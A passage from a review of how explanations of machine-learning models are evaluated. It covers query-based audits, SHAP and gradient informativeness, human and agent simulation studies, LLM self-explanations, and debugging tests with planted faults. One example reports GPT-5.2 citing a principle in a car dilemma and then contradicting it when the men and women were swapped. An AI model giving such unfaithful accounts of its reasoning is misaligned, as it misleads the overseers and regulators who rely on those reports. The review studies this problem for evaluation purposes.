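Specificity is perfect because a model that ignores the feature never changes its output when the feature changes. The formula for sensitivity follows from the limit on the slope. The output cannot jump, so a noticeable change at one value means it has also changed at nearby values. These values fill at least a fraction 2ε/(Lδ) of the range, which is 40% when L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Five random tries then all miss them with probability at most 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the sensitivity is at least about 92%.

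The formula applies when the change is largest somewhere inside the range, with revealing values on both sides. If the change is largest at the edge, the revealing values may fill only 20% of the range, and five random tries detect it about 67% of the time. Three evenly spaced tries, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, are certain to find a revealing value, because the peak is at most a sixth of the range from the nearest try and the revealing values extend a fifth of the range from the peak.

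A steeper model requires more random tries. If L is 10 instead of 1, the revealing values may fill only 4% of the range, and the user then needs 63 tries to reach a sensitivity of 92%. She also has to know L, or an upper limit on it, before she can treat a run of unchanged outputs as good evidence.

The number of queries grows much faster when several features can change together. With ten features and the same settings, the fraction falls to 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 10,000, so the formula gives about 22,000 queries for a sensitivity of 90%. Testing the ten features one at a time would take only 50 queries but would miss any effect that appears only when several features change at once.

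The experiments in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* show that queries are practical for recourse. For one credit model, the researchers tried 500 random achievable values of each changeable feature for each of 23,459 refused applicants. If 1% of a feature's achievable values would lead to approval, there is only a 0.7% chance that 500 tries would all miss them. The queries revealed patterns that no single score could express. For example, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had reduced this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to 55%.

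Queries help less when users do not trust the company that supplies the explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who can query only the model's decisions and the accompanying explanations to check whether they are consistent with one another. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, so no auditing procedure can do it with fewer queries than the lower bound.

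### What a user may know besides the score

Users rarely see an attribution alone. Günther and colleagues extend the analysis to a user who also sees the prediction and knows what class of functions the model belongs to. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the user still considers possible. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

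By this standard, a SHAP explanation is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other points without changing the scores, by using regions small enough to exclude every point that shares a feature value with the input. SHAP is also uninformative for sums of deep trees that each use one feature, even though it recovers each feature's exact contribution to the prediction in those models. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows an upper limit on the tree's depth.

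Gradients are also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because it might be a straight line with tiny, steep wiggles, and the gradient would then describe only the wiggle at that point. They become informative if the user knows that the slope is limited and changes slowly, which a developer could convey by stating how far from the input the gradient stays nearly the same. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single predictions, without such additional information, could satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

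That conclusion may be too strong. Günther and colleagues treat each model as either possible or impossible, without assigning probabilities, so an explanation could fail their test and still help a user whose models are usually simple. An explanation can also pass the test by reducing complexity very slightly, which may not improve any decision.

A user may also have attributions for several inputs. In an additive model, the difference between a feature's SHAP scores at two inputs equals the difference between its contributions there. For 3x − 2x² with a baseline of 0, the score is 1 at x = 1 and 0.88 at x = 1.1, which shows that the output falls between those points. The theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only tests based on the attribution at one input. But computing the second attribution requires running the model on the second input, and comparing the two predictions would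 show the same fall without any attributions.

Other recent results concern what attributions reveal about the data rather than the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning it orders every pair. Two equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them. This is a bigger problem for a scientist who wants to know which feature matters in general than for an applicant who faces one particular model.

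*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients assign importance to features that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor reads a signal plus noise, and another reads only the noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, then with a baseline of zero the two sensors score +5 and −3, although the second reading alone reveals nothing about the signal. The scores correctly describe the model's calculation, but a user would be wrong to conclude from them that the second sensor detects the signal.

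Defenders of attribution can answer Bilodeau and colleagues in a similar way. Sarpong and Commey argue that the choice of baseline determines what question an attribution answers. A score of +1 for 3x − 2x² correctly explains why the output is higher at 1 than at 0. It misleads only a user who wanted to know about 1.1. She could ask for an attribution with a baseline that matches the change she is considering. For the refused applicant, the baseline would be her own file with card use reduced from 65% to 37%. Since nothing else differs, completeness means the attribution to card use must be −11.2, which is her actual score of 29 minus the 40.2 she would get. The lender could find the same number by running the model on both files and subtracting.

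## Predicting what a model will do: tests with people and with trained agents

A lender can run its model on an altered loan application, but an applicant or a regulator without access to the model has to predict the output. Many researchers treat accurate predictions as evidence that a person understands the model, and judge an explanation by how much it improves those predictions.

### Prediction as a decision problem

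In counterfactual simulation, a person predicts the model's output on an altered input, which is the state in this decision problem. The person sees the original input, the model's output for it and the alteration. As in forward simulation, the payoff is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The value of an explanation of the original output is how much it increases the person's accuracy.

Suppose a man has to predict whether the lender would approve the refused applicant if she cut her card use from 65% to 37% of her limit. If he knows only that she scored 29 and needs 40, he has to guess. The SHAP chart, with the averages printed beside it, shows that she loses 10 points because her card use is 25 percentage points above average. If he also knows that the model is linear, he can work out that each percentage point lowers her score by 0.4 points and that the cut would raise it to 40.2,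 so he correctly predicts approval.

The chart helps him because he does not know the model. The ideal agent does, so if the model always gives the same output for the same input, the agent predicts every output correctly without an explanation. With two equally common outputs, the baseline is 0.5, so the theoretic value is 0.5 for any such model. In theory, a simulation test therefore always leaves room for improvement over the baseline, and it measures how much of that improvement people with limited time and memory can achieve.

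### Before-and-after tests with students

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reported the first experiment to isolate the effect of explanations on people's ability to predict what a model will do. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They were tested on two models, one that judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive and one that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

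The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw a set of inputs with their true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of each input. They did this once without explanations and once with explanations of the original predictions. In both tests, a method's score is the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

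Hase and Bansal chose the test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. If it had been right on most of them, participants could have predicted its outputs well just by judging the reviews themselves.

Hase and Bansal also had to stop explanations from leaking the answer. Their LIME display included the model's output, so participants who saw it for a test input could have read off the answer. In three earlier studies, people saw explanations for the same inputs whose outputs they were predicting. A gain from leakage has no practical value, because someone who receives an explanation of a prediction normally has the prediction too. Hase and Bansal avoided the problem in the forward test by explaining only the 16 study examples. Participants then had to remember what they had learned, and some reported finding this hard.

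The students tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model almost always repeats its prediction. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different prediction. Prototype is itself a model. It classifies an input by its closest known example and displays that example with importance scores. Composite combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The two middle columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

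| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on census records and Prototype in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation had any effect. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains. But the intervals are so wide that the tests could have missed useful effects. For Composite on film reviews, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

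Two of the film reviews show when LIME helps. One said that a bad film "has a funny moment or two", and the model classed the review as positive. LIME gave most of the weight to "funny" and "moment", and the altered version kept both words, so a participant could infer that the prediction would not change. Of the six responses from people with LIME or Prototype explanations, five were correct, up from three before they saw the explanations. The other review praised a "bittersweet" film, and the alteration replaced three words and made the prediction negative. LIME had given all three words tiny weights, so participants could not tell from the explanation that changing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after the explanations.

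Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale of 1 to 7. These ratings did not reliably predict whether the students would answer correctly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, repeated the four-phase forward test with 241 people. Their model decided whether an Amazon review was really about a particular brand of chocolate bar. Participants' accuracy changed by −0.5 points with SHAP, by +0.4 with explanations written by the language model GPT-3, and by −3.4 with lists of words typical of the product. GPT-3 was given only a description of the task. The 95% interval for SHAP, estimated from the spread of individual results, is about −3.4 to +2.4 points,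 so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for the ten reviews in the test. Participants ranked the word lists as the most useful of the three methods, although accuracy fell most in the group that used them.

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suspect that many people judged the reviews for themselves instead of imitating the model. Participants were right 70% to 76% of the time before seeing any explanations. Hase and Bansal guarded against this problem by including as many wrong model predictions as right ones, but this experiment did not.

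### Letting people edit the input

Participants in these tests could only study examples that the researchers had chosen. Arora and colleagues instead let people test their own ideas on the model. They chose a task that people do poorly, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, so that participants could not rely on their own judgement. People are right about 60% of the time, while one of the two models, a neural network called BERT, was right 89.8% of the time.

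Each participant first guessed how the model had classified a review. She then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its prediction, without changing the guest's opinion of the hotel. She saw the model's response after each edit. In the 20 training reviews, highlights marked the words that an attribution method rated as important, and the highlights updated as she typed. The ten test reviews had no highlights. On average, participants saw the model's response to 225 different texts over 90 minutes.

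Besides LIME and Integrated Gradients, the researchers tested an explanation of the model as a whole. They trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT on 13,700 more reviews, and its predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of them. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights. A second group saw the same highlights plus the 20 words that pointed most strongly to "genuine" and the 20 that pointed most strongly to "fake".

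| Explanation during training | BERT's output guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped to the other class | Average drop in confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Imitator's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Imitator's weights and 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, even after extensive practice. Guesses about a linear model did not improve either, although its word weights describe it exactly. But when editing test reviews, people who had seen the 40 words flipped the model's prediction about 19 percentage points more often than people without explanations (95% interval 11 to 27). The imitator's weights alone may also have helped with editing, but that result could be due to chance.

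Integrated Gradients raised the share of flipped reviews from 15.0% to 23.6% while the highlights were on the screen, but the benefit disappeared in the test. The highlights describe one review at a time, and participants need something they can apply to the next one. Participants given the 40 words could apply them to new reviews, and about a fifth of that group's edits used them.

Guessing and editing gave different results because a person guessing the model's output has to weigh every word in the review against the others, while a person trying to lower the model's confidence needs only a few words that reliably shift its prediction in one direction. A researcher who measured only guesses would have concluded that the most useful explanation in the experiment had no value.

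### Training an agent on what a participant would see

Studies with people are too expensive for a researcher to try every explanation method. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose screening the methods first with a procedure called SimEvals, which trains a computer program to do the participant's job:

1. The researcher creates many examples of the task. Each pairs what a participant would see with the correct answer. In forward simulation, for instance, an input and its explanation go with the model's output.
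2. She trains a separate model, the agent, to produce the correct answer from that material. She trains one agent for each explanation method and another without explanations.
3. She measures each agent's accuracy on new examples. A higher accuracy means that the material contains more information that the agent can use for the task.

Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first, forward simulation, used Hase and Bansal's census data. The what-if task was to judge whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased, and the data-bug task was to judge whether a model had learned from faulty data. The researchers created the fault by replacing the ages of a tenth of high earners with the average age, 38.

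For the what-if and data-bug tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 online participants for each condition. Each participant practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more. The human results for forward simulation come from Hase and Bansal. Some conditions used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and these curves serve as its explanation.

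| Task | Explanation | Agent | People (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% (±8.8) |
| Forward simulation | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% (±8.5) |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% (±6.9) |
| What-if | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% (±12.4) |
| What-if | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% (±6.1) |
| What-if | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% (±7.2) |
| What-if | None | 60.3% | 48.6% (±5.6) |
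| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% (±11.5) |
| Data bug | GAM | 100% | 64.4% (±7.2) |
| Data bug | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% (±5.4) |
| Data bug | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% (±5.2) |

The forward-simulation rows are the weakest evidence that agents can stand in for people, because Hase and Bansal's students did a different task from the agents. The agents saw an explanation of each input whose output they had to predict, and LIME's weights largely reveal that output. With LIME, the agent was already 94.2% accurate after 16 training examples. The students saw no explanations of the test inputs in the forward test, and the figures for people also include results from the students' counterfactual test.

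The what-if results are more convincing. The sign of LIME's weight for a feature usually answers a what-if question, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that SHAP can fail on this kind of question. People with SHAP scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, although not significantly below people without explanations.

For data bugs, SHAP did better than LIME. A model trained on the faulty data can learn that an age of exactly 38 goes with a high income, and SHAP scores plotted against age would probably show a jump at 38. Since LIME was the best method for what-if questions and the worst for data bugs, a general ranking of explanation methods would have misled one group of users or the other.

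Tests with the agents also showed how many cases people would need to see. With SHAP scores for a single case, the agent detected the data bug only 63.2% of the time, but with 100 cases it was 99.8% accurate. The participants therefore saw plots of 1,000 cases. If they had seen one case at a time, the study would probably have found SHAP almost useless.

People did much worse than the agents with the same material. In the what-if task, LIME raised the agent's accuracy by 39 points and people's by 21. Lack of practice cannot explain the gap, because the agent reached 92.9% after only four examples. Many participants worked out how to use LIME's scores and did very well, but others never worked it out, which is why the interval is so wide. Part of people's gain from SHAP in the data-bug task may have little to do with the information SHAP provides. Participants who saw only predictions were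 right 40.7% of the time, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy by 9 of the 27 points that SHAP added.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating an agent's accuracy as a forecast of people's accuracy, or relying on small differences between agents. In the what-if task, for example, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse with it. The procedure is most useful for ruling out explanation methods, because if even a trained agent can't do the task with an explanation, people are unlikely to succeed with the same information.

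Guo and colleagues object that measuring an explanation's value in isolation understates its potential value to a person who has other knowledge. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of patients, a model is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. If she follows the model half the time when they disagree, she is right 70% of the time. If a note on the screen showed that the model is right only 60% of the time, she would know to trust her own judgment, and her accuracy would rise to 80%. Yet the note is the same for every patient, so an agent trained to make the diagnosis from the model's prediction and the note would gain nothing from the note. The objection matters a great deal for decisions about the patient, but less for simulation, because a doctor's private knowledge of a patient does not reveal what the model will predict.

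### Language models that predict and explain

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models in place of human participants and trained agents. A language model can read a plain-language explanation and predict another model's answer without special training. It can also explain its own answers, and the explanation could contain information that nobody can compute from the input and the answer.

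Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the self-explanations of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The similar cases came from real data, so they were not the unnatural sentences that random changes to a text can produce. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases and calculated a normalised gain:

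NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 0.30. Every model's explanations helped on average, adding 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. That share varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

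The formula assumes that a perfect predictor would always be right. But a language model may give different answers to the same question. If it answers "yes" in 90% of runs, nobody can predict a single run with more than 90% accuracy. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking them each question many times. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 35.6% of the gain, nearly half of the estimated maximum of 77.8%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%.

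For 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve despite that principle.

To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer (Gemma 3 instead of GPT-5, for example). Self-explanations did slightly better for every family. The NSG was 35.9% against 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and 35.0% against 33.2% for Gemma 3. This is evidence that models can report something about themselves that other models can't. But the other models' explanations provided about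 90% of the benefit, so the predictors mostly learned how a capable model would reason about such a case.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanation and answer can both change from one run to the next, so a single run is poor evidence about either. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate. When researchers test how well people predict a model that explains itself, the model may therefore behave differently than it would if it only answered.

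#### Attributions in words against the model's own reasons

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, saw one model's answer and predicted how that model would answer a second question about the same passage. To obtain attributions, the researchers altered parts of the passage and recorded how the answer changed. They used a fixed template to put the results into words, for example by stating that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. The table gives the rise in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across the three models.

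| Explanation of the first answer | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 | 24.0 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most important words | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Model's justification after it answered | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Word with the highest attribution | −1.1 | 0.6 |

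Attributions to whole sentences were more useful than the justifications the models wrote after answering. Attributions to single words, the usual unit for highlights, were useless, which fits Arora and colleagues' results with LIME. Most of the benefit of sentence attributions disappeared when a language model rewrote them as smoother prose.

Step-by-step reasoning may improve predictions partly because it often contains facts that help with the second question. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but none of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when asked for the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. That fact nearly answers the second question, so including it is a form of leakage. Consistent with this, the Llama model's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0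 points for predictions about Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions about the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain required no information specific to Llama.

Hong and Roth checked their ranking by training a small student model to imitate each of the three models, with or without the explanations as extra training material. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the student's imitation. The sentence attributions had helped a predictor that could read them alongside the question, but the student did not reliably learn from them. As in Arora and colleagues' experiment, an explanation can help with the case it accompanies without helping much with later cases.

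It is unclear how well language models represent human readers. The best evidence comes from an earlier paper by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tested both people and language models as predictors. Self-explanations improved both groups' predictions, but the size of the benefit depended on who made the predictions and how the researchers altered the questions. Without an explanation, predictors tended to repeat the model's original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong.

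### Does success at prediction carry over?

Most users want to predict a model's output only as a step towards something else, such as catching its errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the explanations that best help people predict an AI's output also best help them make a real decision. Participants looked at photographs of meals. In the prediction task, 183 people said whether a simulated AI would judge a meal's share of fat to be above a certain level. In the decision task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The AI was right 75% of the time in both tasks.

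One kind of explanation showed four similar meals with known fat content. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. With either kind, participants in the prediction task were right 64% of the time overall, and about 40% of the time when the explanation contained a mistake. But in the decision task, when the AI was wrong, participants who saw example meals reached the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredient lists. If the AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, for example, it would show pictures of fries, and a user could see that they did not match the meal.

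People's preferences were no better a guide. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed example meals, but in the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, though it was worse at exposing errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers think this happened because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, since they have nothing else to go on. Someone making a decision can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation, and may do so if reading the explanation takes effort. In a smaller study, 11 people did the same decision task while thinking aloud. Their preferences resembled those from the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

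This is one comparison between two kinds of explanation, with a simulated AI, so it cannot show how often prediction tests mislead. But in other experiments too, success at prediction did not match success at another task. In Arora and colleagues' study, the group with the lowest accuracy at guessing BERT's output was the best at changing it. In SimEvals, the agent predicted outputs perfectly with LIME but often missed the data bug. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation helps people catch errors or repair a model should therefore test that task directly.

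Some users, though, do need to predict what a model will do. A regulator who reads GPT-5.2's account of the car dilemma may need to know whether the model would treat men and women alike, and that account would lead her to the wrong answer. But the average accuracy that these tests report may not be what she needs either. A model that explains itself well in ordinary cases and badly in the few where it discriminates could still score high, even though its explanations would hide the discrimination from her.

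## Finding faults in a model: debugging and auditing

The direct way to test an explanation as a debugging tool is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people using the explanation find it. The state is the fault the model has, if any. A correct diagnosis, such as "this model relies on the hospital's name tag", scores 1, and a repair earns a score equal to the repaired model's accuracy on new cases. An attribution can help even an ideal reasoner here, because the state is a fact about a model she does not fully know.

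### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers to test 15 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP.

| Bug | How the researchers made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Put a sky behind every bird in the training images and a bamboo forest behind every dog | Attribution maps highlighted the background |
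| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Maps of a mislabelled image looked much the same as when its label was correct |
| Lost weights | Reset the network's weights to random values, starting from the top layer | Maps from some methods hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other images | Maps often looked like those from a model trained on clothes |

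Because of the first bug, the network labelled 97% of pictures showing only sky or bamboo as "bird" or "dog". The attribution maps reflected this well. They scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to maps of the background alone, on a scale where identical images score 1. For mislabelled images, the maps that a method produced with the right and the wrong label scored between 0.73 and 0.99 against each other, so an engineer could hardly have told them apart.

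The methods that failed to reveal the lost weights change how the network passes signals backwards. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, keeps only positive signals. For the clothing images, most of the maps looked alike but ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. A program that compared the numbers could therefore have detected a difference that people would miss by eye, as long as it had a sound model for comparison.

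Influence functions, another kind of explanation, did better with wrong labels. They estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. In a small test on 50 mislabelled images, an engineer checking the training images in order of influence would have had to look through 11% of them on average, compared with about half in random order. Unlike a heat map, the ranked list also lets her correct each wrong label as she finds it.

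Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected models that had been trained on random labels, had their top layer reset, or were tested on breeds absent from their training data. They mostly cited wrong predictions, not the maps, as their reason. The maps added little in these cases because anyone who knew the breeds could already see that the predictions were wrong.

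The model that relied on backgrounds was the only one for which an explanation could have helped much. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its predictions would usually have been right despite this fault. The table gives the average ratings.

| Attribution shown | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
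| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, testers rated the faulty model well below the sound one, though some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. But every tester saw attributions, so the study cannot show how people would have rated the models without seeing any. Testers may also have become suspicious because every beagle stood in a canyon and every pug on a highway, rather than because of the attributions.

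### Faults the user does not suspect

The birds and dogs were an easy case for the attribution methods because the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider a harder one. A hospital gives an engineer a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she does not know that it relies on a tag the hospital prints on its images.

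To study such faults, the researchers trained models on X-rays of knees and hands and on photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of all children in the age group just before puberty. For other models, they planted a striped pattern or a blurred background as the signal. They counted a model trained on the tagged X-rays as faulty if adding the tag to other children's X-rays switched its prediction to that age group more than 85% of the time, and a model as sound if no planted signal did so more than 10% of the time. The table shows how closely the attribution maps for the hand X-rays matched a map that highlighted only the planted signal.

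| Method | Tag, faulty model | Tag, sound model | Blur, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they did so almost as clearly when the model ignored it. With the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag better for the model without the fault (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). No method reliably highlighted the blur, even though the researchers were looking for it.

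False alarms can remove all of an explanation's value. Suppose one model in ten is faulty because it relies on a tag. Releasing a sound model is worth 1, releasing a faulty one is worth −4, and holding a model back is worth 0. Without an explanation, the engineer should release every model, which is worth 0.50 per model on average. If the explanation highlights the tag in 80% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones, she should hold back the models where it is highlighted, which raises the average to 0.55. If it highlights the tag in 80% of faulty models but 50% of sound ones, a model with a highlighted tag has only a 15% chance of being faulty. She should hold a model back only when that chance is above 20%, so she should release every model, as she would have done without the explanation.

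An engineer who does not suspect the tag may never look at a tagged image. To imitate her position, the researchers compared the faulty and sound models' maps of untagged X-rays and concluded that the maps would not alert her. For three of the four methods, though, the similarity for hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. The maps differed, but an engineer who has only the faulty model cannot see the difference. To help her, a method would have to produce maps that look wrong without a sound model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on unknown spurious correlations and concludes that some methods may be effective.

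Concept-based methods depend even more on what the user suspects. TCAV, for example, measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag when the researchers supplied images of tags. But when they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly.

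Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Unlike the 2020 study, it had a control group. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed models, and the table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
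|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that no explanation was effective without the warning and that only TCAV was effective with it, because only that group's median fell below the neutral 3. But whether the explanations had value depends on what happens after a rating of 3. Suppose a company releases a model only when its tester rates it at least 4. Without the warning, the typical tester who saw only predictions would release both models, and with it, only the faulty one. The typical tester with SmoothGrad would release only the sound model, with or without the warning. If the company instead stops a release only at a rating of 2 or lower, SmoothGrad does not change which models are released. The study attached no payoff to the ratings,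 so we cannot tell from it whether the explanations had value. Influence functions did not help the typical tester tell the models apart, since the median was 3 for both models, with or without the warning.

### An explanation built to be correct

When an explanation fails to help, either it lacks the information people need or people cannot use the information it contains. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to separate these causes by including an "oracle", an artificial heat map designed to point to the right answer.

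The researchers recruited people with experience in machine learning for two tasks. In model selection, participants compared two models meant to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one on wrong labels, so that it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 examples, then said which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images and which they would deploy under each of three priorities. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw the correctly trained model's prediction for an image and said whether blurring part of the image would change that prediction.

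Besides the oracle, the researchers tested SmoothGrad and GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network to highlight the image regions that matter most for the prediction. Some groups saw explanations only with the examples, while others also saw them with the test questions.

| Explanation | Shown with | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
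| SmoothGrad | Examples | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | Examples | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM | Examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Examples | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | Examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for the six comparisons in each task, no group that saw explanations differed statistically significantly from the group that saw none. The difference closest to significance was in the model-selection test, where people who saw SmoothGrad maps did 19 points worse than people who saw no explanations (p = 0.010, against a corrected threshold of 0.0083).

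The study was too small to detect most useful effects. After one exclusion, 42 people remained, so each of the seven groups had only five to seven members. The published confidence intervals match a calculation that treats all of a group's answers as independent, about 90 per group for model selection. Even if the answers were independent, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an explanation's effect at the corrected threshold only if the explanation raised accuracy from 68% to about 89%. Detecting a gain as large as the oracle's 7.8 points at the ordinary 5% level would take about 35 people per group. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, both the detectable gain and the required group size are larger than these estimates.

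The oracle result is still informative because the possible gain was so large. For model selection, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if a model had detected a train or bus, and some other object if it had not. When both models made the same prediction, the more confident one had the brighter highlight. Someone who knew these rules could answer almost every question correctly, scoring 32 points above the group without explanations. The 95% interval for the actual gain runs from about −5 to +21 points, so people may have benefited, but by much less than the maps made possible.

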